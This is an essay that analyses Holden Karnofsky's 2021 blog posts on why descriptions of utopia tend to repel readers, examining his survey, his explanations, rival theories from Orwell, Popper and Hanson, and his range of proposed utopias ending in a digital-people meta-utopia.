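# Holden Karnofsky's argument that describing utopia tends to go badly

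## Karnofsky's question and his survey of utopias

A utopia is an imagined society far better than any real one. Thomas More coined the word in the sixteenth century, and writers have described such societies ever since. In December 2021 Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist and blogger, asked why so few of these descriptions appeal to anyone. He argued that a detailed picture of a much better world tends to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. He attributed this to the difficulty of describing such a world, and still believed that people could one day live in one.

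He made the argument in three posts on his blog, Cold Takes. The first, *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, appeared on 7 December and gives his explanation, along with a short account of a survey he had run. In *Visualizing Utopia*, on 14 December, he described a range of possible utopias that he hoped would avoid the problem. *Utopia links* followed on 23 December and is mostly a list of fiction that might give a feel for such worlds. Readers suggested some of it, and Karnofsky added his own picks, many of them ordinary television shows. In an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he had said he would write about why utopia excites so few people and whether that makes the idea futile.

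Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and at the time of the posts he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* introduces him the same way. He later joined the AI company Anthropic. His wife is its president, a conflict of interest he pointed out in a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

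Karnofsky uses "potential utopia" to mean a possible future much better than the present, one that makes use of greater wealth, knowledge and technology than anyone has today. He excludes proposals for alternative communities now and claims about what a change of policy could achieve now. A good deal of the scholarship he was later accused of overlooking is about these excluded subjects.

### Why he wanted good futures discussed

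Earlier in 2021, Karnofsky had published a series of posts arguing that this may be the most important century in human history. His thesis is that advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that the long-run future arrives within decades, and that what people do in the meantime may determine what that future is like. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said this century might determine what kind of civilisation spreads across the galaxy.

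If that is even roughly right, someone has to think about where things are heading. In November 2021, in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Karnofsky compared the world to a ship. Some people row, by pushing science and growth forward and letting others use the results as they like. Others steer, by trying to anticipate future states of the world, such as transformative AI, utopia and dystopia, and acting accordingly. A month later he complained that there was plenty of discussion of dystopia and very little of utopia.

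Karnofsky thought the imbalance did harm in two ways. People who consider only how badly the future could go will make skewed decisions about it. And if the very idea of utopia seems absurd, people may be tempted to dismiss the question of humanity's long-term direction and focus on the next few years. That would neglect part of what he saw at stake in a global catastrophe, which harms the people it strikes and may also prevent everything that could have come after them. The second loss matters greatly only to someone who believes that what comes after could be very good, so a person who finds every picture of a good future repellent has lost, without quite noticing, much of the reason for preventing catastrophes.

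Some people also doubt the value of progress in general. They grant that falling poverty is good but expect more knowledge and power to bring little else, since humanity will create new miseries as fast as it cures the old ones. Karnofsky suspected that this outlook comes partly from fiction, in which the dystopias are acclaimed masterworks and the utopias are "creepy slogs".

Very little of this depends on AI. Karnofsky said he was interested partly because he thought the long-run future could arrive surprisingly soon, but that the case holds without that belief. He acknowledged the common objection that the distant future is too hard to reason about. His only answer was the saying that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, which probably won't persuade readers who find the objection convincing.

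### The search for existing work

A few years before the posts, Karnofsky looked for people already working on the question. He hoped to find social science, such as analysis of which social arrangements might work well given much more wealth and better technology, or data on which descriptions appeal to which sorts of people. The only relevant field he found was utopian studies, which he judged to be rooted in literary criticism. The main anthology, Gregory Claeys and Lyman Tower Sargent's *Utopia Reader*, takes nearly all its material from fiction, especially for the twentieth century. Most of the utopias in it were very old, and he found them unappealing. He remarked that auction theory has a large and thriving literature, and thought there ought to be a few dozen papers on where society hopes to end up.

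Karnofsky also attended the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, a very small event and the only conference he could find on the subject. Most of the people there were literary scholars who had written a paper or two on utopia, and when he asked why they had come, a common answer was that it was close by. They talked a lot about dystopia, and they often used "utopian" as an insult, meaning roughly someone who naively thinks they know how the world should be set up. One participant associated the idea with totalitarianism. Karnofsky had already polled people about utopias, and he had the impression that the others found this pretty goofy, which he conceded it might have been.

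Bonnie Johnson heard "utopian" used quite differently, as praise, at the society's 2018 meeting in Berkeley. In *The Party of Utopia* (Johnson, 2019), she writes that this was a happy surprise because she was so used to hostility towards utopias. Karnofsky does not say which year he attended, so they may have been at different meetings, and Johnson came as a sympathiser who wanted the society to draw in a wider range of people. Her history of the field also complicates his account. Sargent, the anthology's co-editor, trained as a political scientist, and in 1967 he divided the subject into intentional communities, literary utopias and utopian social theory, which makes literature one branch of three. Attendance at the conference hovered around 45 for its first decade and later reached 180, so whether "very small" is accurate depends on the year. But Johnson also supports Karnofsky in reporting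 that papers on intentional communities had stagnated while the conference grew, and that people who live in such communities had stopped taking part.

The programme for the Berkeley meeting, the Society for Utopian Studies' *Conference Abstracts* (2018), includes talks on the imaginary worlds of Margaret Cavendish, a commune in 1840s Wisconsin, college radio in the 1950s, and medical marijuana in Republican states. Naomi Jacobs proposed to discuss the "anxiety of utopian authorship" in Ursula K. Le Guin, meaning the nagging doubt about whether one is entitled to write a utopia at all. That is close to the mood Karnofsky described, in which people mostly examined why anyone would want to design a utopia. Mark Jendrysik conceded in his abstract that "utopian" may have come to mean a childish dream, though he thought the desire for a better world was still alive. The society still meets, and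 chose *Interconnections between Utopia and Dystopia in Times of Crisis* as the theme of its 49th annual meeting, in Portland in November 2026.

Readers of the posts told Karnofsky that he had missed some people who study utopias. One brought up Juan Pro Ruiz, a historian who coordinates HISTOPIA, a group of about thirty researchers studying utopian projects and experiments from the nineteenth century to the present. According to this reader, Pro Ruiz thinks that serious exploration of utopias can help people find their way to a better future. Another reader recommended *Envisioning Real Utopias*, by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. "Real utopias" was also the theme of the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in 2012, when Wright was the association's president, and its *A Sketch of the Real Utopias theme and program* (2012) lists fifty thematic panels.

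Psychologists have also studied utopian thinking. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* treats it as a widespread human tendency and one of the drivers of cultural change. On this account, a vision of an ideal society can move citizens to criticise their own and try to change it, but it can also lead them to withdraw into an impossible dream.

Serious scholarship on utopia exists both inside and outside literature departments, so Karnofsky's picture of the field was too bleak. Most of it addresses different questions from his, though. HISTOPIA studies what people in the past imagined and tried. Wright wanted institutions that could work in something like present conditions, which Karnofsky's definition excludes. Karnofsky was looking for something narrower, an account of how people might live well with far more wealth and technology, along with evidence about which versions they would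 want, some of which he ended up collecting himself.

### The survey

Karnofsky collected the descriptions of utopia he found most appealing in existing writings and added some of his own. He then had several hundred people rate them on a five-point scale. He says in one place that he recruited these people through Positly, and in another that he used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Positly selects and screens Mechanical Turk workers for researchers, so he probably means the same people both times.

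None of the full descriptions averaged as high as 4. Single properties of a good society scored much higher. According to Karnofsky, "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each averaged 4.5 or more.

The winning description was about freedom. People may do whatever they like so long as they do not interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and they choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Technology and wealth have advanced so far that everyone can afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Karnofsky thought it resembled the utopia of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He had not expected it to win, since the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government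 "performed horribly", though he gives no figure for it. He also concluded that merely describing a utopia makes it sound planned from the top down, which people dislike.

### What the scores can show

The gap between the parts and the whole is the most interesting result, and some of it may be arithmetic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a utopia has ten features, that 90% of people like each one, and that whether a person likes one feature doesn't depend on whether they like the others. Then about 35% of people (0.9¹⁰) would like all ten, and about two-thirds would object to at least one.

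Suppose also that people give a 5 to anything they accept in full and a 2 to anything with a feature they dislike. A single feature then averages 4.7, and the complete package averages about 3.05. Karnofsky found the same kind of gap, but here it appears without anyone finding the package dull or alien. Any long enough list of specific commitments would score lower than its individual items in the same way, including one describing an ordinary town.

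The 35% figure depends heavily on the assumption that people's opinions of each feature are independent. The share who accept the whole package could be as high as 90%, if the same tenth of the population dislikes every feature, or as low as zero, if each feature offends a different tenth. Real tastes presumably fall somewhere in between, and they cluster, because someone who objects to communal child-rearing may well object to communal dining too. The illustration also assumes that people reject the whole package if they dislike one feature. A respondent who roughly averaged the features would rate the package about as highly as its parts.

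We also don't know whether the full descriptions had much in common with the individual properties. The three properties Karnofsky quotes each remove something bad, such as hunger, that almost everyone wants gone. A full description also has to say how people spend their days, and people disagree more about that. Separating the effect of length from the effect of content would require rating every feature of a description on its own and then rating the whole description, which Karnofsky does not report doing.

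He also reports averages, which are little guide to how many people would be content. A description scores 3.9 if nine people in ten give it a 4 and the tenth gives it a 3, in which case everyone finds the place fairly pleasant. It also scores 3.9 if 72.5% of people give it a 5 and the rest give it a 1, in which case a large majority would love to live there and more than a quarter would hate it. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes, as Karnofsky did, that different people might end up in different kinds of good world.

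The freedom description's win is hard to interpret because the description includes much besides freedom. Everyone in it can afford food, housing and education, which a left-leaning respondent could easily read as the end of poverty and rate more highly for that reason. One commenter who had looked at the full results noted that Karnofsky also tested the description without its mention of happiness, wealth and fulfilment, and that this shorter version came third. This is the closest the survey comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the freedom part does well on its own and that the omitted part helps.

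The same commenter pointed out that the other utopias in the top five all stressed an end to scarcity, and that even the shorter version implies one, since people who can do whatever they want presumably have the means to do it. Perhaps many people value freedom only if they have the means to use it. A better test would have varied freedom and plenty independently.

Similarly, the government-centred utopia's low score may reflect Karnofsky's wording as much as the respondents' view of government, because he wrote the description himself and mentions only one version.

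In his posts, Karnofsky does not give the exact number of respondents, their ages or countries, the number who rated each description, the order in which they saw the descriptions, or the wording of the question they answered. The wording matters because "Would you want to live here?" and "Is this a good society?" could easily produce different rankings. The number of ratings per description matters most for the ranking. If individual scores typically spread about 1.2 points around the average, 300 ratings would estimate the average to within roughly 0.14 of a point, and 50 ratings only to within about 0.33. With 50 ratings, the gap between first and third place could easily be due to chance.

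## Why detailed utopias put readers off

Karnofsky gives a separate reason for each of the three faults he finds in detailed utopias.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

The dullness of utopias comes from a lack of conflict. Karnofsky points out that people get much of their satisfaction from overcoming challenges, or just contending with them. Friendships depend on trouble too, since jokes often come at someone's expense and people grow close by solving a problem together, or sometimes just by suffering through it. When Karnofsky thinks about his own life, he thinks about what he hopes for, what makes him nervous and what he has got through, and most utopias seem to leave little room for any of that. He also suspects that he instinctively imagines his relationships in a utopia as different from the ones he has.

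Karnofsky credits George Orwell with a similar point in an essay he dates to 1948, but the essay, *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, appeared in Tribune in December 1943 under the pseudonym John Freeman. Orwell noticed that the poor Cratchit family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem truly happy, and he thought this was because they had enough to eat for once and Christmas comes only once a year. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell agreed that everyone wants those things gone, but he doubted that anyone wants to live in the world Wells imagined. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

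Orwell's explanation goes further than Karnofsky's. He suspected that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot even imagine it, except as relief from something bad. If he is right, an author can't fix a dull utopia by adding challenges, which could work if the problem were a lack of challenge. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, treat happiness as a possible by-product, and avoid detailed prophecy.

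Describing a utopia in detail makes it seem homogeneous. People in the real world live in many different ways, and any one way of life will appeal to only a small fraction of readers. This wouldn't matter if readers saw the life described as one among many. They do so with a novel about fishermen, because they already know that most people don't fish. But they know an invented world only from its description, so they are liable to assume that everyone there lives as described, and then to wonder what could make them, to which the obvious answer is coercion. Karnofsky thinks this may be why utopias often feel totalitarian, and why there is perhaps more fiction about false utopias than about real ones.

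Utopias also sound alien because people value more things about their present lives than they could list. An invented world is much less detailed than the real one, so a reader who imagines moving there feels that something is missing. Karnofsky adds that most people are conservative in a non-political sense. They improve things one step at a time, and a world too many steps away makes them uneasy. He guesses that today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, or even fifty, though it is probably much better than theirs.

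He offers no evidence for that guess, but the philosopher Agnes Callard illustrates the attitude in *Utopia*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she hosts with the economist Robin Hanson. She describes people who feel completely fine the day after a spouse dies, and others who are miserable for thirty years after every death. Most of us find both terrible, while our own period of mourning, which Callard puts at about three months, seems just right. Hanson suggests that people can like a world only once they have lived in it for a while, and that even our own would repel us if we met it as an abstract description.

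If people judge a society by how much it differs from what they know, their horror is weak evidence that the society is bad and no evidence that it is good. A medieval peasant who was horrified by something in our world might have been right about it.

### Walden Two and Brave New World

B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) is about a community that applies behavioural psychology to daily life. Karnofsky picked it as a fairly recent and intellectually serious attempt at a utopia, working from Wikipedia's summary of the plot. Members work four hours a day on average and can choose a new workplace each day. Unpleasant jobs earn points that buy extra leisure. Everyone has ample food and sleep and spends the rest of their time on things like music, literature, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence of the summary sounds like an improvement on life today, at least for most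 people. But when he pictures life there as a whole, he sees fake smiles and half-hearted tennis, and feels "a vague, ominous pressure not to complain".

More detail makes the community less appealing to Karnofsky, until it reminds him of a dystopia. Its members raise children collectively, and personal thanks are taboo. A code of self-control encourages members to credit their achievements to the community, and counsellors help them follow it. Nobody uses force, which Karnofsky finds even creepier because he imagines that everyone is scared of something they can't identify.

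Karnofsky suggests that communities tend to seem creepier as their descriptions get more specific, but the added details aren't neutral. A taboo on saying thank you is a real restriction, and readers may dislike it because they like thanking people. To show that detail itself is the cause, one would have to add details that nobody could object to, such as the layout of the gardens, and see whether the community still seemed creepier. The summary also leaves out most of the jokes, quarrels and personalities that make any setting bearable, and *Pride and Prejudice* would sound fairly oppressive too if a summary listed only the customs of the gentry.

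The dystopia he has in mind is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), whose society has wealth, peace and advanced technology. Those conditions ought to produce a utopia, and many of the characters insist they have. Karnofsky argues that Huxley makes the place horrifying by exaggerating the same three features. The state engineers and raises all children, and romantic choice and monogamy seem to have disappeared. One character describes having to wait nearly four weeks for a lover as a horrible experience. An outsider called the Savage says he wants poetry, danger and sin. A ruler replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and to have syphilis, cancer and typhoid, and the Savage says he claims all of these.

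Readers often admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a dystopia, but Karnofsky suspects that this is "the kind of transmutation that writes itself", because describing any future world in enough detail worries readers.

That is a little unfair to Huxley, whose readers have good reason to be horrified. A state that manufactures its citizens takes away their choices, however anyone describes it. *Brave New World* is therefore better evidence that a rich, peaceful society can be bad than that good societies sound bad. *Walden Two* supports Karnofsky's argument better, because Skinner meant his community to be attractive and Karnofsky imagined much of the menace.

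### Nozick's framework and the trouble with abstraction

An author can avoid all three faults by describing less. If the author promises freedom and leaves daily life unspecified, readers can assume they'll keep whatever they like about their present lives. Karnofsky's main example comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people's rights, enforces contracts, and does very little else. He worried that it might seem "pale and unexciting", and turned to utopian thought to show that it could inspire people.

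Nozick starts from the idea that people differ too much for one society to suit them all. *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a sympathetic guide from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how he lists some forty people, including Socrates, Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Frank Sinatra and the reader's own parents, and asks whether one kind of life is best for each of them. He therefore proposed a meta-utopia, in which anyone may found or leave a community. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. One might be a kibbutz and another might centre public life on worship, and Nozick allowed that perhaps none would choose capitalism. The framework excludes only visions that depend on force.

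Nozick distinguished between design devices, in which someone works out the best pattern for society and builds it, and filter devices, in which people try many patterns and abandon the ones that fail. He thought human beings were far too complicated for anyone to design a society for them, and he argued that even if one community were best for everybody, filtering would be the best way to find it. His model draws on the core, an idea from mathematical economics. An arrangement is in the core if no group of people could do better for themselves by breaking away, so a community that passes this test holds together without anyone forcing its members to stay.

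The framework deals quite well with the three faults Karnofsky identifies. People who want struggle can found a community with plenty of it, no single way of life applies to everyone, and those who like the present can go on living much as they do now. But it assumes that people can leave. A child who has known only one commune, or an adult with no money, may be allowed to leave but have nowhere to go. The description of freedom that won Karnofsky's survey avoided part of this problem by stipulating that everyone is rich.

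Karnofsky complains that the framework is hard to picture and so isn't very compelling. This is awkward for Nozick, who brought in utopia to make the minimal state exciting. Stressing choice gives readers nothing to picture, but describing how people spend their days brings back the three faults. Because a description can be more or less specific, this is a trade-off, though Karnofsky calls it a kind of paradox. His own survey suggests that vagueness does less harm than he feared, since the most popular description was rather abstract.

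In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a related distinction between concrete and sublime utopias. Concrete utopias are specific and on a human scale, like that of a friend he mentions who hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith worries that such pictures are far too small, and is not much concerned with whether they appeal to people. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which great apes consider evolving into humans and look forward to having lots of bananas.

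A sublime utopia stresses how far the future exceeds our understanding. That avoids the apes' mistake, but it can leave the description empty. Heaven as eternal union with God is less parochial, but also less exciting, than heaven as a place where angels sing hymns and families reunite. Abstract utopias share this weakness, but they aren't necessarily hard to understand. Nozick's framework, for example, is abstract, but anyone can understand it.

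Carlsmith's remedy is to start from the best moments people have already had. Someone recalls an experience of love or beauty that showed them life could be better than they had realised, then imagines going much further in the same direction. Such moments prove that life can be at least that good. Carlsmith thinks it can be much better, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts and is far from the physical limits. He concedes that human values might prevent people from appreciating anything much deeper than what they have now.

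The method handles homogeneity well, because each reader supplies their own moments. Orwell's argument about contrast is a bigger problem, because the best moments may get much of their force from the ordinary days around them. The method also leaves out how people would live together, which is what Karnofsky was looking for.

### Rival explanations

Many people distrust utopias because of what utopians have done in power. In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, Karl Popper argued that the utopian method itself leads to violence. A utopian believes that rational politics must begin with a blueprint of the ideal state. But science cannot settle which ideal is right, and argument often can't either, so supporters of rival blueprints behave like followers of rival religions. Reaching the goal also takes a long time, and the goal has to stay fixed or the sacrifices made for it will be wasted.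 Since people change their minds, the planners end up suppressing criticism as well as competitors. Popper advised fighting concrete evils such as poverty and disease instead, because people agree about those much more easily than about ideals.

Karnofsky admits that he doesn't know these arguments well. He replies that strong views about what should be legal today seem risky in the same way, and attract much less scorn. He opposes the idea that ends justify means, now or in the long-run future, and regards it as a separate topic from visualising utopia. His comparison with present-day politics misses that voters can reverse a law after a few years, whereas Popper's planners must hold to one aim for generations. But Karnofsky is right that picturing a good society is different from imposing one. Popper had no objection to political ideals as such, and he ended with a demand close to Nozick's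 framework, that everyone have the right to arrange their own life as far as is compatible with the equal rights of others.

Karnofsky can accept Popper's explanation, fear of violence, alongside his own. That fear may well be why "utopian" became an insult, but it doesn't explain why the tennis in *Walden Two* sounds joyless.

Isaiah Berlin, the other critic Karnofsky mentions, held that genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no society could fully realise them all. If Berlin is right, a perfect society is impossible. But Karnofsky's definition requires only a future much better than the present, which Berlin's argument does not rule out.

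One reader of the posts thought that homogeneity was the main obstacle, and that nearly everyone should like a utopia in which people design their own communities and compete for status and attention, much as they do in sport. This explanation changes only the relative importance of Karnofsky's three causes. Another reader blamed literature, which needs tension and so cannot do justice to a world without any. Karnofsky had similarly noticed that the utopias he considers most successful today, *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, mostly show advanced civilisations dealing with hostile ones. But he denies that utopias put readers off only because they are poor entertainment. His reaction to *Walden Two* supports him a little, since he was put off by a list of working hours and hobbies, which has no plot for a lack of tension to spoil.

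A reader also suggested that people are afraid of hope. He or she had asked friends why they didn't want to live forever, and some seemed to feel that they had spent years making peace with death and did not want to be tempted by a false promise. In *icely's shortform*, a 2026 thread on the forum LessWrong that cites Karnofsky's dilemma, one participant proposed that people have evolved to reject anything too good to be true. Both suggestions imply that a more attractive description could meet more resistance, because people would have more to lose by believing it. That would be a problem for Karnofsky's plan to describe utopia better, though neither suggestion gives any reason to think a good future is impossible.

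Hanson gives a less flattering explanation in *What Hypocrisy Feels Like*. He argues that people think about remote, abstract matters in ways that make them look good to others, and about concrete matters in ways closer to what they really want. On his account, they praise peace and justice in the abstract but crave rising above other people, preferably in a fight they can present as a fight for justice. A utopia described in detail gives them no injustice to fight and no good opportunity to get ahead, so they recoil and come up with a respectable reason for it.

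If Hanson is right, the description accurately shows readers a world without the thing they want most, and they would probably dislike living there too. Karnofsky quoted the argument in his list of links and called it very interesting, but didn't answer it.

The evidence for Hanson's theory is thin. He cites a study of 87,000 British people in which life satisfaction depended on how their income ranked against others' rather than on the amount. One reader calculated that moving up ten percentage points in rank raised satisfaction by only about 1.8%, which is too little to show that rank is the main thing people care about. Another objected that the theory can't be disproved, because Hanson can dismiss any denial as hypocrisy. But it could be tested against Karnofsky's by showing readers a utopia full of difficult shared projects, such as exploring an ocean. If Karnofsky is right, readers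 will warm to it. Hanson's theory implies they will only if they can see themselves coming out ahead of someone. A third reader suggested checking whether people who expect to lose the contest for status like utopias more than others do.

The philosopher William James visited something like a utopia in person. On the Minds Almost Meeting podcast, Callard recounts his trip to Chautauqua, an orderly resort community with lectures, athletics and soda fountains, and no crime or poverty. James went for a day and enjoyed it so much that he stayed a week, but when he left he was astonished to feel relief and a longing for something savage. He had experienced Chautauqua directly, so its dullness seems to have come from the place and not from a poor description. Karnofsky can reply that James was one visitor, and that a middle-class resort with a single way of life is a poor stand-in for a world with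 many.

Callard doubts that the planners could have fixed the problem by adding struggle. If they threw everyone into a pit for an hour a day to climb out, people would know that someone had arranged the difficulty for their benefit, and it would feel fake. Her argument is too broad if it covers every invented difficulty, since runners know that a marathon is unnecessary and still care about finishing. But unlike the people in Callard's example, runners choose the difficulty they face.

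## The range of utopias he offered instead

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky described several utopias, from conservative to radical. He wanted to avoid both a detailed picture of one world, which he expected to fail like every other such picture, and a bare promise of freedom. The most conservative utopia is today's world with a few specific improvements, and the most radical keeps nothing of today's world. He assumed whatever wealth, technology and good policy each world requires. He thought none of them is feasible now, but all had a decent chance of becoming feasible one day.

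Karnofsky expected readers to find the conservative worlds too modest and the radical ones too frightening, and hoped they would conclude that they'd be happy with something in between. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a reader might start to miss today's world before the improvements become large enough to inspire them, in which case no point on the range would suit them.

### The two ends

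The most conservative utopia is the world exactly as it is now, except that nobody gets cancer. People still die, suffer and struggle, but it's hard to deny that this would be an improvement. Karnofsky then invites readers to list whatever else they would remove without hesitation. His own examples are other diseases, hunger, racism, sexism, and violence that the people involved haven't agreed to, which excludes martial arts. Removing all of this would make an enormous difference to many people. This world also avoids the three faults, since readers already know what the rest of it is like, but it isn't very exciting.

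This utopia also becomes less conservative as the list of evils it removes grows. A cure for cancer would leave most people's daily lives much as they are. But without violence there would be little need for armies or prisons, and without racism or sexism many people would think differently than they do today. Karnofsky doesn't describe how these evils disappeared, and readers might find that process more alien than the resulting world.

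At the radical end, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time. They might be in a stupor, calmly enlightened, or reliving one lovely moment forever without remembering the previous times. Nobody suffers in this utopia, but it has all three faults in full. Karnofsky knows that many people regard it as a dystopia, and he includes it only to mark the end of the range.

This world is a problem for his larger argument that people recoil from utopias largely because utopias are hard to describe. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, could defend constant pleasure the same way and dismiss everyone else's horror as a failure of imagination. Karnofsky gives no test for telling a good world that sounds bad from one that really is bad.

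### Ambition, with and without jealousy

Karnofsky says he would be excited about the next world, though he thinks people can do better. Its inhabitants spend much of their time on art, games and science far more ambitious than today's. In one artwork, the viewer enters a virtual version of the twentieth century and lives through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life. The person marries at about 25, and the marriage is a highlight of their life until it slowly and painfully falls apart. Soon after the divorce, they wander into a bar and hear a song that perfectly fits the moment, and the simulation ends. People call the whole work a "song" and judge it as one. Another work, which they call a "sandwich", has a similarly elaborate build-up to a perfectly timed meal. People also fight realistic wars in which the dead leave the game, and play basketball games in which anyone can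 have the abilities of a professional.

In this utopia, everyone has good health without working for it, control over their own body and property, and enough resources to live comfortably and make things. People can trade, but no one can trade away a guaranteed minimum, and popular creators end up richer than others. Some people promote other people's work or manage its finances, and some only enjoy it. A creator who can't interest anyone in helping does the chores alone. People argue about taste, make fun of each other's favourites and get jealous. Many fail to become the artist, critic or scientist they wanted to be. Romance, family life and religion go on much as they do now.

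The main gain is that nobody depends on a government or an employer for comfort, health or physical safety. The rivalry keeps life from being dull, and the variety of tastes and careers keeps it from being homogeneous. This utopia is somewhat alien because much of today's economy is gone.

Karnofsky expects some readers to want more meaningful work, such as saving lives. He replies that most people don't do such work today, and that those who do aren't noticeably happier or more fulfilled, as far as he can tell. This only partly answers the complaint, since people who want to save lives usually want to be needed, whether or not it makes them happy. But any world without desperate need would leave that wish unmet, and nobody would preserve a disease like cancer so that doctors could feel needed.

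To give a feel for this world, Karnofsky recommended ordinary television in his *Utopia links* post. In *The Great British Baking Show*, *Glee* and *Ted Lasso*, most of the drama comes from competition and relationships, with little violence or poverty. He was less sure about *Friday Night Lights*, which may have too much hardship off the field. A reader, Kenny Easwaran, suggested the film *Her*, in which a man recovering from a break-up starts a relationship with an AI operating system. The film has plenty of heartache, but the world's bigger problems seem to be gone. Karnofsky advised trying several shows, because nobody wants to live among people they don't like, and he admitted that all of them were a stretch. They are still a decent reply to the charge that utopia would be dull, since millions of people care who wins a baking contest. But the contestants have jobs and bills to go back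 to, and people who enjoy watching a show for an hour might not enjoy living in it.

In the more radical version of this world, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone much calmer. People have the same art and roughly the same careers, but they suffer far less when they fail, envy each other less and rarely look down on anyone. Karnofsky finds that this brings back a little of all three faults. One is homogeneity, since almost everyone now has the same temperament, while the earlier world had room for anxious people as well as calm ones. As an example of this world's television, he suggests *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*, a police comedy about nice, happy people in which the crimes hardly matter.

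In *Characterising utopia* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed possible improvements to individual lives, relationships and humanity overall, such as the end of ageing, loneliness and war, rather than describing whole worlds. He knew the improvements didn't add up to one coherent story and preferred it that way, because he thought grand narratives were more seductive but also more likely to miss the point. He also listed changes he couldn't call good or bad, such as much less privacy or the merging of separate minds.

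Ngo's list covers friendship and community in much more detail than Karnofsky's worlds do, and readers can take what they like from it. But a list doesn't show whether its items fit together. Ngo hopes for friendships that last for thousands of years, and also for lives with distinct phases, in which a person's later goals might make no sense to people still in an earlier phase. Two old friends could easily end up in different phases. Karnofsky's worlds are sketchy, but he combines features within each one, which is how he notices that calm has a downside.

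### Digital people and the four doors

Karnofsky's last option relies on digital people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he explained that the simplest way to picture one is as a computer simulation of a specific person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to virtual hunger or weather just as that person would. Digital people could copy themselves and run much faster or slower than biological humans. Whoever controlled their environment could rule out disease and hunger, and could make it impossible to punch someone by never transmitting the punch's signals. A tyrant with the same control could do almost anything to them.

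In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky argues that digital people would be conscious. He imagines replacing the neurons in his brain one at a time with devices that send the same signals. His behaviour would never change, and he would never notice his thoughts growing dimmer, because noticing would change his behaviour. He concludes that he would end up with a digital brain and the same consciousness as before. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue will reject that conclusion. Karnofsky concedes that neuroscientists are nowhere near able to copy a brain. He thinks digital people could arrive within decades only because advanced AI might greatly speed up research.

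Karnofsky recommended Alicorn's story *Chaser 6*, which is set in such a world. Everyone in it is digital. They make copies of themselves, fix each copy in a mood that suits a task such as gardening or studying, and share the memories among all the copies. He expected some readers to find it utopian and others dystopian.

In his meta-utopia, every citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors. Behind them are today's world without its clear evils, the world of constant pleasure, the world of art and rivalry, and a calmer version of the world of art and rivalry. Citizens choose a door and a rule for reconsidering. One might choose to always remember the waiting room and be able to return by silently reciting a pass code. Another might choose to forget it, then find themselves back there after ten years, free to resume the same life or try another door. They live long enough for about two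 tries of 60 to 70 years behind each door, or at least 480 years altogether. Anyone can design a new world, including one with its own waiting room, and add it to the list.

Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly plausible and satisfying, although he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds behind the doors. He acknowledges that it moves back towards the abstract. It is easier to picture than Nozick's framework because it comes with four sample worlds, though these are no more vivid than before. Its citizens also have a better chance of leaving a community they dislike, since no material needs keep them there. Karnofsky doesn't explain what happens to a child born behind one of the doors, who never chose that world, or to a husband whose wife goes back to the waiting room and picks another, which might feel to him a lot like a death.

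The option to forget is harder to defend. To protect the decision to forget, Karnofsky adds in a footnote that people who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince those who don't. So a person who chose ten years of forgetting might be miserable by the second year without knowing they could leave, and nobody could persuade them of it. In the *FAQ*, Karnofsky had imagined, as an illustration, laws requiring that digital people be fully informed of their situation. That is a sensible protection, and people in the waiting room can give it up.

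On the other hand, someone who knows they can leave at any moment may find it hard to take their troubles seriously, and forgetting removes that problem, which is close to Agnes Callard's complaint about artificial struggle. People also bind themselves when they join an army or take monastic vows, and we don't usually think this makes their choice unfree. But a soldier, unlike someone who has forgotten, knows what he signed and can at least ask to be let out. A ten-year limit helps, and an automatic return for anyone in severe distress would help more, though it would make the hardship less real. I would call the first choice free, but not fully the years that follow.

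Somebody also has to run the waiting room, approve new worlds and keep the doors working. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, published in April 2022, Karnofsky turned from ways of life to institutions, though he didn't mention utopia. He asked what rules people should choose for a company or a country if starting from scratch. One idea he liked was to pick 1,000 Americans at random and give them several months to choose a president. Another was to give each representative an equal share of the budget, so a group with 20% of the votes would control 20% of the money. A third was to have the public choose a new constitution every so many years, which would do for a society roughly what the ten-year return does for a person.

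His reasons were mostly practical. Several organisations had told him that no standard structure suited them, including an AI company whose decisions might change the world and shouldn't rest with its shareholders. New countries, perhaps in space, will also need constitutions someday. His third reason was more personal. He feels torn between ethical theories, and he thinks resolving that conflict is a bit like getting a parliament to agree. As with utopia, he found little existing work on the subject. He also warned that a lot depends on who is in charge and what their habits are, so even a well-designed system could go wrong under bad management.

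### Small steps

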